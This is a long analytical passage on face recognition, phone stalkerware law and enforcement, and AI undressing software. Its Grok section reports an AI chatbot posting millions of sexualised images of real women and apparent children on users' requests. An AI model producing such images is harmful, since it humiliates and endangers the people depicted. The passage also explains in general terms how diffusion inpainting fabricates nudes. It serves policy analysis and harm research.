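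Every improvement in face recognition makes the loss of anonymity worse. A stranger who saw a woman leave a clinic or attend a protest usually could not learn her name. With face search he can, and he can also search old photographs of the same event. She can't change her face as she would a password. An accurate search harms her more than an inaccurate one because she has no mistake to correct.

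The benefits also grow with accuracy. Police have used Clearview to identify abused children, and a search can also clear an innocent person. Requiring a judge's approval for each search could keep many of these benefits while preventing routine identification of crowds. The case for this requirement does not depend on the error rate, so it would have made as much sense in Tampa in 2001 as it does now.

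### Rite Aid and IntelliVision

Face recognition products on sale can perform poorly even when the best algorithms perform well. In two FTC cases, buyers and sellers relied on face recognition without enough evidence that it was reliable.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft. Its staff added tens of thousands of pictures to the database, many of them blurred images from security cameras or phones. When the system reported a match, employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Over five days the system matched a single stored picture with customers more than 900 times, in more than 130 shops across the country. No one could have visited that many shops in that time, so many of the matches must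 have been false.

In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. The agency mainly charged the company with unfairness, alleging that it had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had not trained staff properly about false matches, and had put the technology disproportionately in areas where most residents were not white. One supplier had expressly declined in its contract to promise accurate results. Rite Aid still relied on the technology, which harmed its customers. The unfairness charge let the FTC protect them even though they had not bought the system.

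IntelliVision, a Californian company, was a more ordinary case of overclaiming. It advertised its software as among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias, and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the training pictures showed only about 100,000 people, and that the company had made extra images by altering them. In NIST's tests, IntelliVision's algorithms did not rank among the top 100, and their error rates varied by sex and region of birth.

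Like the Evolv order, the settlement bars such claims without reliable tests but lets the company keep selling its product. Better results in NIST's tests may have made overclaiming easier, because a buyer who has read that face recognition is nearly perfect has less reason to doubt a weak product.

### Face search in smart glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that a person wearing ordinary-looking glasses could identify strangers on the street. They streamed video from Ray-Ban Meta camera glasses to a computer, which sent the faces to PimEyes, a public face search site. A language model picked a likely name out of the web pages PimEyes found, and other sites supplied addresses and phone numbers. The students called the system I-XRAY and did not release the code. They built it from products anyone could buy, and Meta had never advertised its glasses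 for this purpose.

Meta was also working on face recognition for its smart glasses. In June 2026 *WIRED* found code for a feature called NameTag in the glasses' phone app. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that parts of the code had been there since January but did not appear to be switched on. Meta said it was only exploring the technology. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), the code could turn faces into biometric signatures and store unrecognised ones on the phone, and the app was on 50 million phones. Meta removed the code a day after *WIRED*'s report but denied that the two were connected. *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) also reports the removal.

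Removing the code took away the easiest way to use the glasses to identify people, but a wearer can still send pictures to a public search site. The main protection for people nearby is a small white light that comes on when the glasses record. Horne reports that some owners disable it. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) cites a survey by the German campaign group HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal.

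Regulators and campaigners were reacting to the glasses' camera well before any company had sold such glasses with face recognition to the general public. *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) describes bans and investigations in several countries. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports on a letter in which the US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey called the product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders."

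Soares reports that five European governments have asked for a common EU position and named face recognition as one of the risks. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, says she is confident in the existing rules. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board said in a non-binding statement that makers cannot shift their legal duties onto wearers.

The lawsuits make different claims. In November a federation of German consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban for failing to tell buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law, and began proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising. Meta and Ray-Ban could answer both complaints by changing what they tell customers. Dutch groups want a court in Amsterdam to halt sales of Meta's glasses and order changes to those already sold. Better advertising would not meet those demands. The court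 expects to rule by 24 December.

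## Phone spyware and the role of advertised purpose

Phone-monitoring apps are a good test of how much a seller's apparent purpose matters, because they have similar abilities but are advertised for different purposes. An app that secretly copies the messages on a phone, for example, works the same way whether its seller advertises it to worried parents or to jealous husbands.

### What the apps collect

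Stalkerware is the usual name for software that lets one person secretly monitor another's phone, although researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. The buyer typically needs access to the phone for a few minutes to install the software, and can then follow the owner's activity from a website.

Much of the data these apps collect also has ordinary uses. Theft-recovery apps report where a phone is, and employers' software can log messages and browsing on company devices. Maier, Tanczer and Klausner (2025) note in *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* that child-monitoring apps often track location and read messages and call logs.

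The table compares three products that American authorities acted against. The details come from the Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App* and two FTC complaints, *In the Matter of Support King, LLC* and *In the Matter of Retina-X Studios, LLC*.

| | StealthGenie | SpyFone Xtreme | TeenShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised mainly to | People who suspected a partner | Parents and employers | Parents |
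| Texts, emails, photos and contacts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Recording of phone calls | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Listening through the microphone | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

The products were not identical, since TeenShield apparently didn't record sound, but every feature on its list would also work on an adult's phone. Maier and colleagues report that when hackers broke into two stalkerware companies in 2018, the exposed messages included some about school that seemed to be from children and one that began "You cheated".

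### Searching as an abuser would

Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues, in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), looked for apps that an abusive partner could easily find. They started with a few phrases such a person might search for, then repeatedly searched for the related phrases that the search engine suggested. They covered the web and the official app stores, then used a trained classifier to pick out the relevant apps.

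Researchers identified several hundred apps that someone could use to spy on a partner. Dozens were overt spyware. Most were "dual-use" apps, which have a legitimate purpose, such as child safety or theft recovery, but also work well for spying. In the slides *IPV spyware*, Chatterjee puts the number of relevant apps in the thousands. Any such count depends on how suited to spying an app must be for researchers to include it.

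The researchers also contacted sellers' support staff, posing as a woman who wanted to secretly track her husband. Only one of the companies that replied warned her against it. The others mostly reassured her that he would not notice. Some sellers bought advertisements for searches about spying on partners, and some blog posts about such spying redirected readers to an app's website. A company could therefore describe its product as a child-safety tool in the app store and still attract customers who wanted to watch a spouse.

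Antivirus and anti-spyware programs failed to flag the dual-use apps. After hearing of the findings, Google tightened enforcement against apps for tracking a partner and restricted related ads and store searches. According to the slides, dual-use apps will and should stay in the stores, and potential victims need better tools to detect them.

A follow-up by Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues (2022), *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, shows how many apps a ban on the capability might affect. According to Maier and colleagues, it classified 3,988 of 51,868 apps from Google's store (about 8%) as dual-use. Many were parental-control apps. The simplest example of a dual-use app comes from *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of Android's defences against stalkerware. An app for finding a lost phone can also show where a partner is.

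### What Section 2512 prohibits

Congress passed the main American criminal law on such products in 1968, long before mobile phones. According to the Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, legislators had in mind gadgets such as a transmitter hidden in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links or fountain pens.

Section 2512 of govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to manufacture, possess, sell or ship a device if its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The seller must know this or have reason to know it. The test concerns the capability a device is mainly good for, not everything it can do. Legislators therefore left out the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, though these can also pick up private conversations.

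A separate provision makes it a crime to advertise *any* interception device in a way that promotes secret interception, even if the device has mainly innocent uses. The department adds that this holds even when the recording itself would be lawful because one person in the conversation had consented. A shop may therefore sell an ordinary voice recorder but risks prosecution if it advertises the recorder for bugging people.

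Section 2512 is a claim-based rule, but unlike deception law, it can punish a seller for a true claim. The FTC charged CMG with deception because its advertised listening service did not listen to anyone. A seller who truthfully advertises a device that listens to people can go to prison under Section 2512 for up to five years.

The section exempts telephone companies and government agencies in the normal course of their work. It also covers only communications, so it probably wouldn't apply to an app that reported only a phone's location.

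### StealthGenie and the "spousal cheat" market

In September 2014 the Justice Department announced the first criminal case over the advertising and sale of a phone spyware app. The defendant was Hammad Akbar of Lahore, Pakistan, whose company, InvoCode, sold the app StealthGenie. Two of the four charges concerned advertising.

Much of the evidence of the app's purpose came from Akbar's marketing. The business plan described the target market as "spousal cheat", meaning people who suspected a partner of infidelity or "just want to monitor them". The website focused largely on buyers who did not own the phone they would monitor, and it advertised the app as untraceable. Prosecutors also alleged that Akbar and his associates had made up the customer testimonials, but did not charge him with deceiving his customers.

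The prosecutors also relied on the app's design. One of them said StealthGenie had "little use beyond invading a victim's privacy". Cindy Southworth of the National Network to End Domestic Violence, quoted in the ABA Journal's *Maker of eavesdropping and surveillance app indicted*, objected above all to its secrecy: "The fact that it's running in surreptitious mode is what makes it so foul".

Akbar pleaded guilty in November 2014, and Infosecurity Magazine's *First Ever US Spyware Conviction as Danish Man Pleads Guilty* reports that he had to pay $500,000. He did not serve a prison sentence. The Department of Justice's *Federal Court Shuts Down Spyware Product Permanently* announced that a judge had permanently shut the app down. Because Akbar admitted the offence, no jury had to decide whether the same program would still have been "primarily useful" for secret interception if it had been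 advertised only to parents.

### SpyFone and the FTC's finding of "pretext"

Scott Zuckerman's company, Support King, marketed its SpyFone apps more cautiously, as tools for monitoring children and employees, and repeated this purpose in a disclaimer. The FTC still charged both Zuckerman and the company, and dismissed the stated purpose as "a pretext".

The FTC's evidence came mostly from the product. SpyFone's apps had no visible icon, and the company told buyers how to hide them more thoroughly. Buyers also had to switch off some of the phone's security protections. SpyFone also advertised a way to send fake text messages that seemed to come from the monitored phone. The FTC reasoned that parents and employers would not typically want to send fake messages or switch off a phone's protections, especially when they could buy less risky products.

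That reasoning is only partly convincing. Maier and colleagues note that apps from outside the official stores can be harder for children to get around, so a parent whose child keeps evading ordinary controls might accept weaker security on the phone. The fake messages are much harder to explain as child protection.

The FTC's main allegation was that selling secret monitoring without taking reasonable steps to ensure lawful use was an unfair practice, because it injured the people whose phones buyers monitored. This charge did not require the FTC to prove what Zuckerman intended. The agency also alleged deception about data security, after a hacker accessed the data of about 2,200 people in 2018.

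The FTC had used the same approach against Retina-X, which sold three similar apps. The company marketed MobileSpy for monitoring children or employees, and PhoneSheriff and TeenShield for monitoring children only. It had issued between 4,600 and 5,700 licences for each. In its complaint, the FTC treated each app's stated purpose as a pretext, so giving an app a more wholesome name did not protect the company.

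The FTC (2021) announced that Zuckerman and Support King had agreed to a ban from the surveillance business, the first such ban it had obtained. The commissioners approved the order 5–0. The company also had to delete the data it had collected illegally and tell phone owners that someone might have monitored them.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted Commissioner Rohit Chopra as hoping that other authorities would consider criminal charges, including under the Wiretap Act, which includes Section 2512. Zuckerman does not appear to have faced any such charges.

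### pcTattletale

In the case of Bryan Fleming, who ran pcTattletale from Michigan, the app's purpose was harder to dispute. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* describes a YouTube video in which he recommended using the app on a spouse who might be dishonest and promised that the spouse would not be able to see it.

In late 2021 a Department of Homeland Security investigator posed as a marketer who wanted to promote the app for a commission. Fleming sent him advertising banners, one of which read "Cheating Husband? #1 catch a cheater spy app." He said more women wanted to catch their men than the other way round. The investigator then posed as a woman trying to install the app on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help. A search of Fleming's emails found real customers with similar requests.

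Fleming had also given himself some cover by warning against unlawful use on his website and listing families and employers, as well as spouses, among its customers. According to Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026), the security company had described pcTattletale in 2021 as a vendor of "employee and child-monitoring" software. The disclaimer did little to protect him once investigators had the video, the banners and the emails.

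The maker of pcTattleTale pleaded guilty in January 2026, in the first successful American prosecution of a stalkerware seller since StealthGenie. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* reports a fine of $5,000 and no prison time. An investigator had paid $99.99 for a subscription, so the fine equals about 50 sales at that price. The business had already closed in 2024, after a data breach exposed more than 138,000 customers.

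### The case for judging by purpose

A ban on every app that can read messages or track a phone would stop a mother from checking who is contacting her ten-year-old, and might stop a company from managing phones it owns. Maier and colleagues cite a report that about 80% of British parents use some form of parental control, though this includes simple filters on home broadband. A rule based on purpose doesn't restrict any of these people and focuses on sellers who invite customers to break the law.

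Critics reply that a seller can keep the app and change the advertisement, which seems to have happened after 2014. Maier and colleagues report earlier research suggesting that the StealthGenie indictment prompted some sellers to stop advertising to people with "cheating partners" and to emphasise monitoring children and employees. The security company Sophos described makers of mobile spyware as trying to walk "a fine line" by advertising such uses. Sellers of undressing apps later got into app stores similarly, by listing them as something else.

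The history of mSpy, another monitoring app, shows how much the wording of its advertising can help a product stay on the market. In October 2014 the Department of Justice (2014) accused a user of illegally possessing mSpy, StealthGenie and a third program, alleging that all three were primarily useful for secret interception. Ten years later, Maier and colleagues found mSpy, among other apps, when they searched as a parent would.

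Not all sellers reworded their advertising. According to his plea agreement, Fleming began offending as early as 2017, less than three years after Akbar's conviction, and later advertised directly to people who wanted to spy on their partners. He may have thought the risk was small because there had been only one prosecution.

### Sales after enforcement

Maier and colleagues searched Google in 2024 with 15 phrases that parents might use. From 900 results, they picked out 44 Android apps available only outside Google's store. They then examined the 20 whose websites were most popular and compared them with 20 apps from the store.

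Of the 20 outside apps, eight matched published technical signs of stalkerware, half had no privacy policy, and three sent sensitive data without encryption. As a group, they hid themselves on the phone and lacked specialised parental-control features that the store's apps had. The researchers chose popular products, so the eight-in-20 figure does not describe the whole market. The published signs also come from products that investigators already know, so they may miss new products.

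Still, the comparison suggests how an authority could check a seller's wording. If an app supposedly made for parents is better at hiding itself than at limiting a child's screen time, the advertisement is poor evidence of the app's purpose.

Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Record that a study she worked on found 17 stalkerware products on the market in 2025, down from 20 in 2021. The drop could have many causes, and the count does not measure how many people used the products. Galperin said she could count on one hand the companies that had faced consequences, and that many sellers operate outside the United States.

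Even a ban on a named person is hard to enforce. Techdirt's *Stalkerware Banned By The FTC Is Still Doing Plenty Of Stalking* (2022) describes server files that appeared to connect Support King to another monitoring product, SpyTrac. Zuckerman denied any affiliation. He later asked the FTC to lift or loosen its order, and EPIC (2025) reports that the agency refused on 8 December 2025.

Sellers can avoid the advertising offence by rewording their advertising, because the offence depends on what they say in public. Rewording should work less well against the "primarily useful" test, but neither Akbar nor Fleming required a court to apply that test to an app with innocent advertising. Rewording did not defeat the FTC's unfairness charges, which were based on how the product worked and what the seller did to prevent abuse. However, the agency has brought so few of these charges that they are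 weak in practice.

### A rule against hiding

A narrower capability-based rule could prohibit hidden monitoring rather than all monitoring. Google's store already requires monitoring apps for parents and employers to show a persistent notification on the phone, but its rules don't cover apps installed from elsewhere. A law could extend the requirement to those apps, and sellers could not avoid it by advertising a different purpose.

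Such a law would have some drawbacks. A theft-recovery app is less useful if the thief can see it, and some parents have serious reasons to watch a child secretly, for example when they suspect that an adult is grooming her. Legislators could make an exception for an owner tracking a stolen phone, though an abuser who bought his partner's phone might try to use the exception. Legislators would also have to prevent sellers from making the notice optional. Retina-X's apps showed an icon by default, but the buyer could turn it off, and the company explained how.

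## How undressing software came to work, and whom it harms

Undressing software turns a picture of a clothed person into a fabricated nude. An abuser needs only a photograph to use it, and he can often copy one from the woman's social media page, whereas installing spyware usually requires a few minutes with her phone. Like X-ray spectacles, the software can't see through clothes, but it produces pictures that look as if it can, and these harm the women they show.

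### From prank apps to DeepNude

In the early years of smartphones, developers revived the X-ray joke as an app. A typical one laid a stock drawing of bones over the camera picture and moved it as the user tilted the phone. Others promised to show bodies under clothing but displayed a ready-made picture instead. Users who believed the promise lost the price of the app or the time they spent watching its advertisements, but the app did not harm the strangers they pointed their phones at.

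Google's app store now bans apps if their developers claim the apps can undress people or see through their clothes, even as a joke, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. Because the rule depends on the developer's claim, it covers a harmless fake advertised as having X-ray vision but not a working tool advertised as a dress-up game. Google has to rely on its separate rules against nudity to act against such a tool.

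DeepNude, a desktop program released in 2019, was the first widely known product of this kind that worked. Its anonymous developer told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that advertisements for X-ray glasses in old magazines had inspired him. He withdrew the program within days of Motherboard's article that June, saying the world was not ready for it. By then it had more than 95,000 active users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Copies kept circulating, and other people built new services from them.

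### How the software invents a body

DeepNude used two neural networks that its developer trained against each other. One network altered a picture of a clothed woman, and the other tried to tell the result from a real nude photograph. Each time the second network succeeded, the training procedure adjusted the first, until its pictures were hard to tell from real ones.

Most newer tools use diffusion models instead. To train one, developers take a huge number of pictures and blend each with random noise:

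noisy picture = √*s* × original picture + √(1 − *s*) × noise

The picture is untouched when *s* is 1 and pure noise when *s* is 0. The model learns to estimate the noise in the noisy picture. To create a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, until something resembling the training pictures appears. It can also replace one part of a photograph, using the rest as a guide so that the new part matches the pose, the lighting and the visible skin. Photo-editing companies sell the same technique for removing unwanted objects, such as lamp posts, from pictures.

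An ordinary photograph captures light that bounced off the woman's clothes, so it contains no record of the skin under opaque cloth. Sony's camcorder and the airport scanners, by contrast, measured radiation that came back from the body itself. Undressing software guesses what the body might look like from other people's bodies, so it leaves out a scar that the clothes cover and may add a mole that she doesn't have. A device that really saw through clothes would work on men as well as women, but Ding and colleagues cite an early study which found that DeepNude could not produce images of men, because its training pictures showed only women.

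The old claim is therefore still false if taken literally. But the software can make a convincing nude with a woman's face on it, which is what matters to her, so it harms the women pictured and not only its buyers.

Many of these services did not have to develop their own model. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) explains that they typically build on general-purpose image models that anyone can download and modify, including by removing the safeguards. The developers of those models had trained them on enormous collections of internet pictures that included pornography. Since late 2022, researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants adapted to reproduce a particular real person's likeness.

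### Counting the sites and apps

In October 2020 the security company Sensity described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that ran a version of DeepNude. A user sent it a photograph and got back a fabricated nude. By the end of July 2020, channels linked to the bot had publicly shared such pictures of at least 104,852 women. In a poll of the bot's users, 63% said they were most interested in women they knew in real life.

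The business then moved to ordinary websites. In *A Revealing Picture* (2023), the research company Graphika counted 34 providers with 24 million visitors in one month. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2024), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues went through 20 popular sites screen by screen. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. Only half mentioned that users should have the woman's consent, and fewer asked users to confirm it. Half also offered to show her in a sexual act.

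In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, tested apps from Google's and Apple's app stores on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. It found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a clothed woman nude or barely dressed. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen after the group and CNBC contacted them.

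| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensity | To July 2020 | Women in fabricated nudes shared on one bot's channels | At least 104,852 |
| Graphika | One month in 2023 | Visitors to 34 providers | 24 million |
| Tech Transparency Project | To January 2026 | All downloads of 64 apps | 705 million |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to March 2026 | Average monthly visitors to 181 sites | 40.1 million |

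These figures don't form a single growth curve. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list is longer partly because it includes face-swap sites and general image editors that could produce sexual pictures. Someone who visits three sites also probably counts as three visitors.

The 705 million downloads show how many people have had an undressing tool within reach, not how many have used one. Many of the apps are popular video makers or face-swap toys, and most people who installed them may never have tried to undress anyone. The apps had earned $117 million in total, or about 17 cents per download. Their reach is still worrying, because a boy who would never search for an undressing site may already have an app on his phone that can do the same thing.

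Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tried to put AI-generated faces on AI-generated nude bodies in 155 face-swap apps, and 70% of the apps had no technical safeguard against it. No developer described their app as an undressing app. Some developers seem not to have known that their apps could produce nude images. One told the Tech Transparency Project that his dress-up app, with more than 10 million downloads, "should not behave in this way", and released a fix the same day.

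Prices have also fallen. DeepNude cost $50, while some current sites charge as little as $1 a picture after a few free ones.

### Grok on X

Until late 2025, someone who wanted to make and spread a fabricated nude had to find a tool, upload a photograph, wait for the result, and post it somewhere else. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how Grok reduced these steps to one. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok's account would post the altered picture underneath, where she and everyone else could see it.

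The company had already moved towards sexual content. In August 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), Grok's own website added a "Spicy Mode" that could produce full nudity. On X, requests for Grok to undress people increased through December, when the company introduced new image-editing features. On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls.

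On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours from 5 January and, according to TechSpot, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour for the other leading sites combined.

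On 3 January Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image generation to paying users. Verified users had made 22% of the images until then, so if they had continued at the same rate, output would have fallen by about 78%. The following week X said it would stop Grok's account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

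By then several governments had opened investigations, and in November 2026 two American states sued. The company says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). That wording suggests that people had broken through a barrier, but AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough.

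### How researchers reached three million

The best-known figure, three million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results. The group classified 12,995 of the images as sexualised, or 65%, and applied that share to the total:

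0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

That is about 190 images a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000.

The sample was large enough that the margin of sampling error for the main figure is only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for images of children is proportionally less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

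The estimate depends much more on the definition of a sexualised image. The group counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The picture of Musk in a bikini fits that definition. Images counted whether or not the person was real or had consented, so three million is an estimate of sexualised images rather than victims.

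It is also unclear how far people checked the software's labels. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes the classification as AI-assisted. A spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Both descriptions may be true if staff checked the labels.

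Other researchers used different samples and definitions. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, used a Google model to classify 20,000 images and checked 100 by hand. Conger and colleagues ran two models on 525,000 images, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and then reviewed a selection.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images with people in minimal clothing | 53% |
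| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and got one | About 3% |

The three early studies produced fairly similar estimates, given how much their methods differed. Even the most cautious estimate, by Conger and colleagues, implies 1.8 million images of women in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

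### Grok after the restrictions

The fall to 3% partly reflects a change of definition, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where the user had explicitly asked for such a picture. But there was also a real drop, since AI Forensics repeated its own measurement and found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by mid-January.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 33,000 posts asking for such changes in February and 15,000 in March, but concluded that Grok appeared to have stopped producing the pictures altogether. Fontana and colleagues, whose evidence is better because they compared the pictures before and after editing, found that Grok was still producing them for much of the same period. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok and used a model to examine the 50,041 that contained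 a generated image they could still load. The model flagged 2,643 of these, and a person reviewed each one and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user seemed to be asking for a picture of himself or herself.

Only 5% of the confirmed cases involved swimwear, while more than half involved some other sexualised outfit. X had promised to block revealing clothing "such as bikinis", and its filters may have been too focused on that example. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases, which X could have prevented by suspending their accounts.

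Other companies had meanwhile built Grok into their own products. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* found that Grok's own phone app refused to undress a woman, but a small developer's chat app that used Grok showed her naked from the waist up. The developer said he'd had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content".

### Harm to the people in the pictures

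Most targets are women, and many are not famous. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, and only 6% of all the images showed a recognisable public figure. Some of the worst cases began when teenage girls posted photographs of themselves with innocent requests, such as to be drawn as a ballerina. Men then replied demanding that Grok sexualise the same photographs, and Grok's account posted the results.

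Schools have had this problem since at least September 2023, when girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys they knew had shared fabricated nudes of them. The youngest girl was 11. Daffalla and colleagues cite a count of incidents publicly reported since 2023, which covers 90 schools and more than 600 students. The true number must be much higher, because most schools and families have good reason to keep incidents quiet. When Thorn, an American child-protection group, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, about 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

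The pictures often come from the school itself. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which three Tennessee teenagers allege that abusers used yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of them. It would be hard for a girl to avoid appearing in such photographs. Children can also get the software easily. Of the 163 undressing sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could open from Britain, only two checked the user's age. The Tech Transparency Project's second investigation found 31 undressing apps rated suitable for minors.

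Fontana and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 75 people about the effects of image-based sexual abuse, which included immediate distress, isolation and broken relationships. The study covered both real and fabricated intimate pictures, so it can't show whether fabricated ones are less harmful. Ding and colleagues describe women withdrawing from online life for fear of harassment.

Getting a picture removed can be difficult. In an experiment that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported sexual images on X as non-consensual, and X had removed none after three weeks. X quickly removed images they reported as copyright violations. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl, alleges that X hid the Grok images of her from her own view while everyone else could still see them, and that police advised her to make her account private.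 No court has ruled on these allegations, which Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) summarises.

### Buyers who still get cheated

Gibson and colleagues never uploaded a picture to the 20 sites they studied because they thought it would be unethical, so their list of features shows only what the sites advertised. Some sites may deliver nothing. Others show a blurred result and charge to reveal it, so buyers can't know what they will get before paying.

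Criminals also use the promise of undressing software to spread malware. In October 2024 the security company Silent Push reported that FIN7, a Russian-speaking criminal group, was running at least seven websites that advertised a free DeepNude generator. Visitors who tried to download the program, or uploaded a photograph for a free trial, were offered a file containing malware that could steal their passwords. FIN7 has also been involved in ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Someone who tried the program on an office computer could therefore also expose their employer to extortion.

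Even a payment page that looks honest offers the buyer little protection. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payments on 28 sites and found that some "pay by card" buttons led to cryptocurrency transactions, which are much harder to reverse than card payments. The buyer is also unlikely to complain, because he would have to admit what he had wanted to see and, in many places now, to an attempted crime. The site's operator may have his email address, his payment details and the photograph he uploaded, which would be enough to blackmail him.

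The woman in the photograph is still not protected if the tool is fake, because a stranger now has her picture and may know what the user wanted to do with it.

### Whether an obvious fake harms less

A fabricated nude can harm someone in two ways. If people believe it's real, she may lose a job or a relationship, or pay a blackmailer. It can also humiliate or frighten her even if nobody believes it. A more realistic picture increases the first danger much more than the second.

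The Grok episode is good evidence for the second. Anyone who saw one of the pictures on X could also see the request for it just above, so probably few viewers of the original thread thought it was real. Women were still distressed. Conger and colleagues quote one who replied under a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". Some of the pictures were not meant to be believable. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that Grok added a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that public humiliation was a common motive, and people can use an obvious fake to humiliate someone.

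Images without nudity can also cause harm. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges in her complaint that some of the images removed her hijab, and she regards its removal as an attack on her religious identity. A viewer who knew nothing about her might see only a woman with uncovered hair.

Ding and colleagues say that the cruder fakes of the 2010s were also extremely harmful to the women they showed. That is plausible, but realism could still add to the harm. A convincing picture can humiliate a woman and also deceive her employer, and it can still do both after someone copies it to a site that doesn't show the original request. To measure the difference, researchers would have to ask many targets how realistic their pictures were and what happened afterwards, which nobody seems to have done.

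Some obvious fakes probably do little harm. Fontana and colleagues' cases include a request to put Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume. That is much less serious than a fabricated nude of a schoolgirl, mainly because Trump is powerful and used to ridicule, while the girl has to face classmates who have seen the picture.

Labels can help only with the first kind of harm. DeepNude's paid version stamped the word "FAKE" in a corner of each picture, where a user could easily crop it out. Even if he left the stamp in, classmates who already knew the picture was fake could have passed it round.

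## How the law on undressing software changed

When DeepNude appeared in June 2019, very few laws dealt with fabricated nudes. Over the next seven years, lawmakers first penalized sharing such pictures, then making them, and finally began to restrict the software.

### Sharing a fabricated nude

Virginia was one of the first American states to act, amending its law against spreading real intimate pictures to cover fake ones made from someone's photographs. The amendment took effect on 1 July 2019, days after Motherboard's report on DeepNude, but legislators had passed it months earlier. Prosecutors must prove that the person who shared the picture acted maliciously and meant to coerce, harass or intimidate. A boy who shows a picture to his friends to impress them could argue that he had no such intent.

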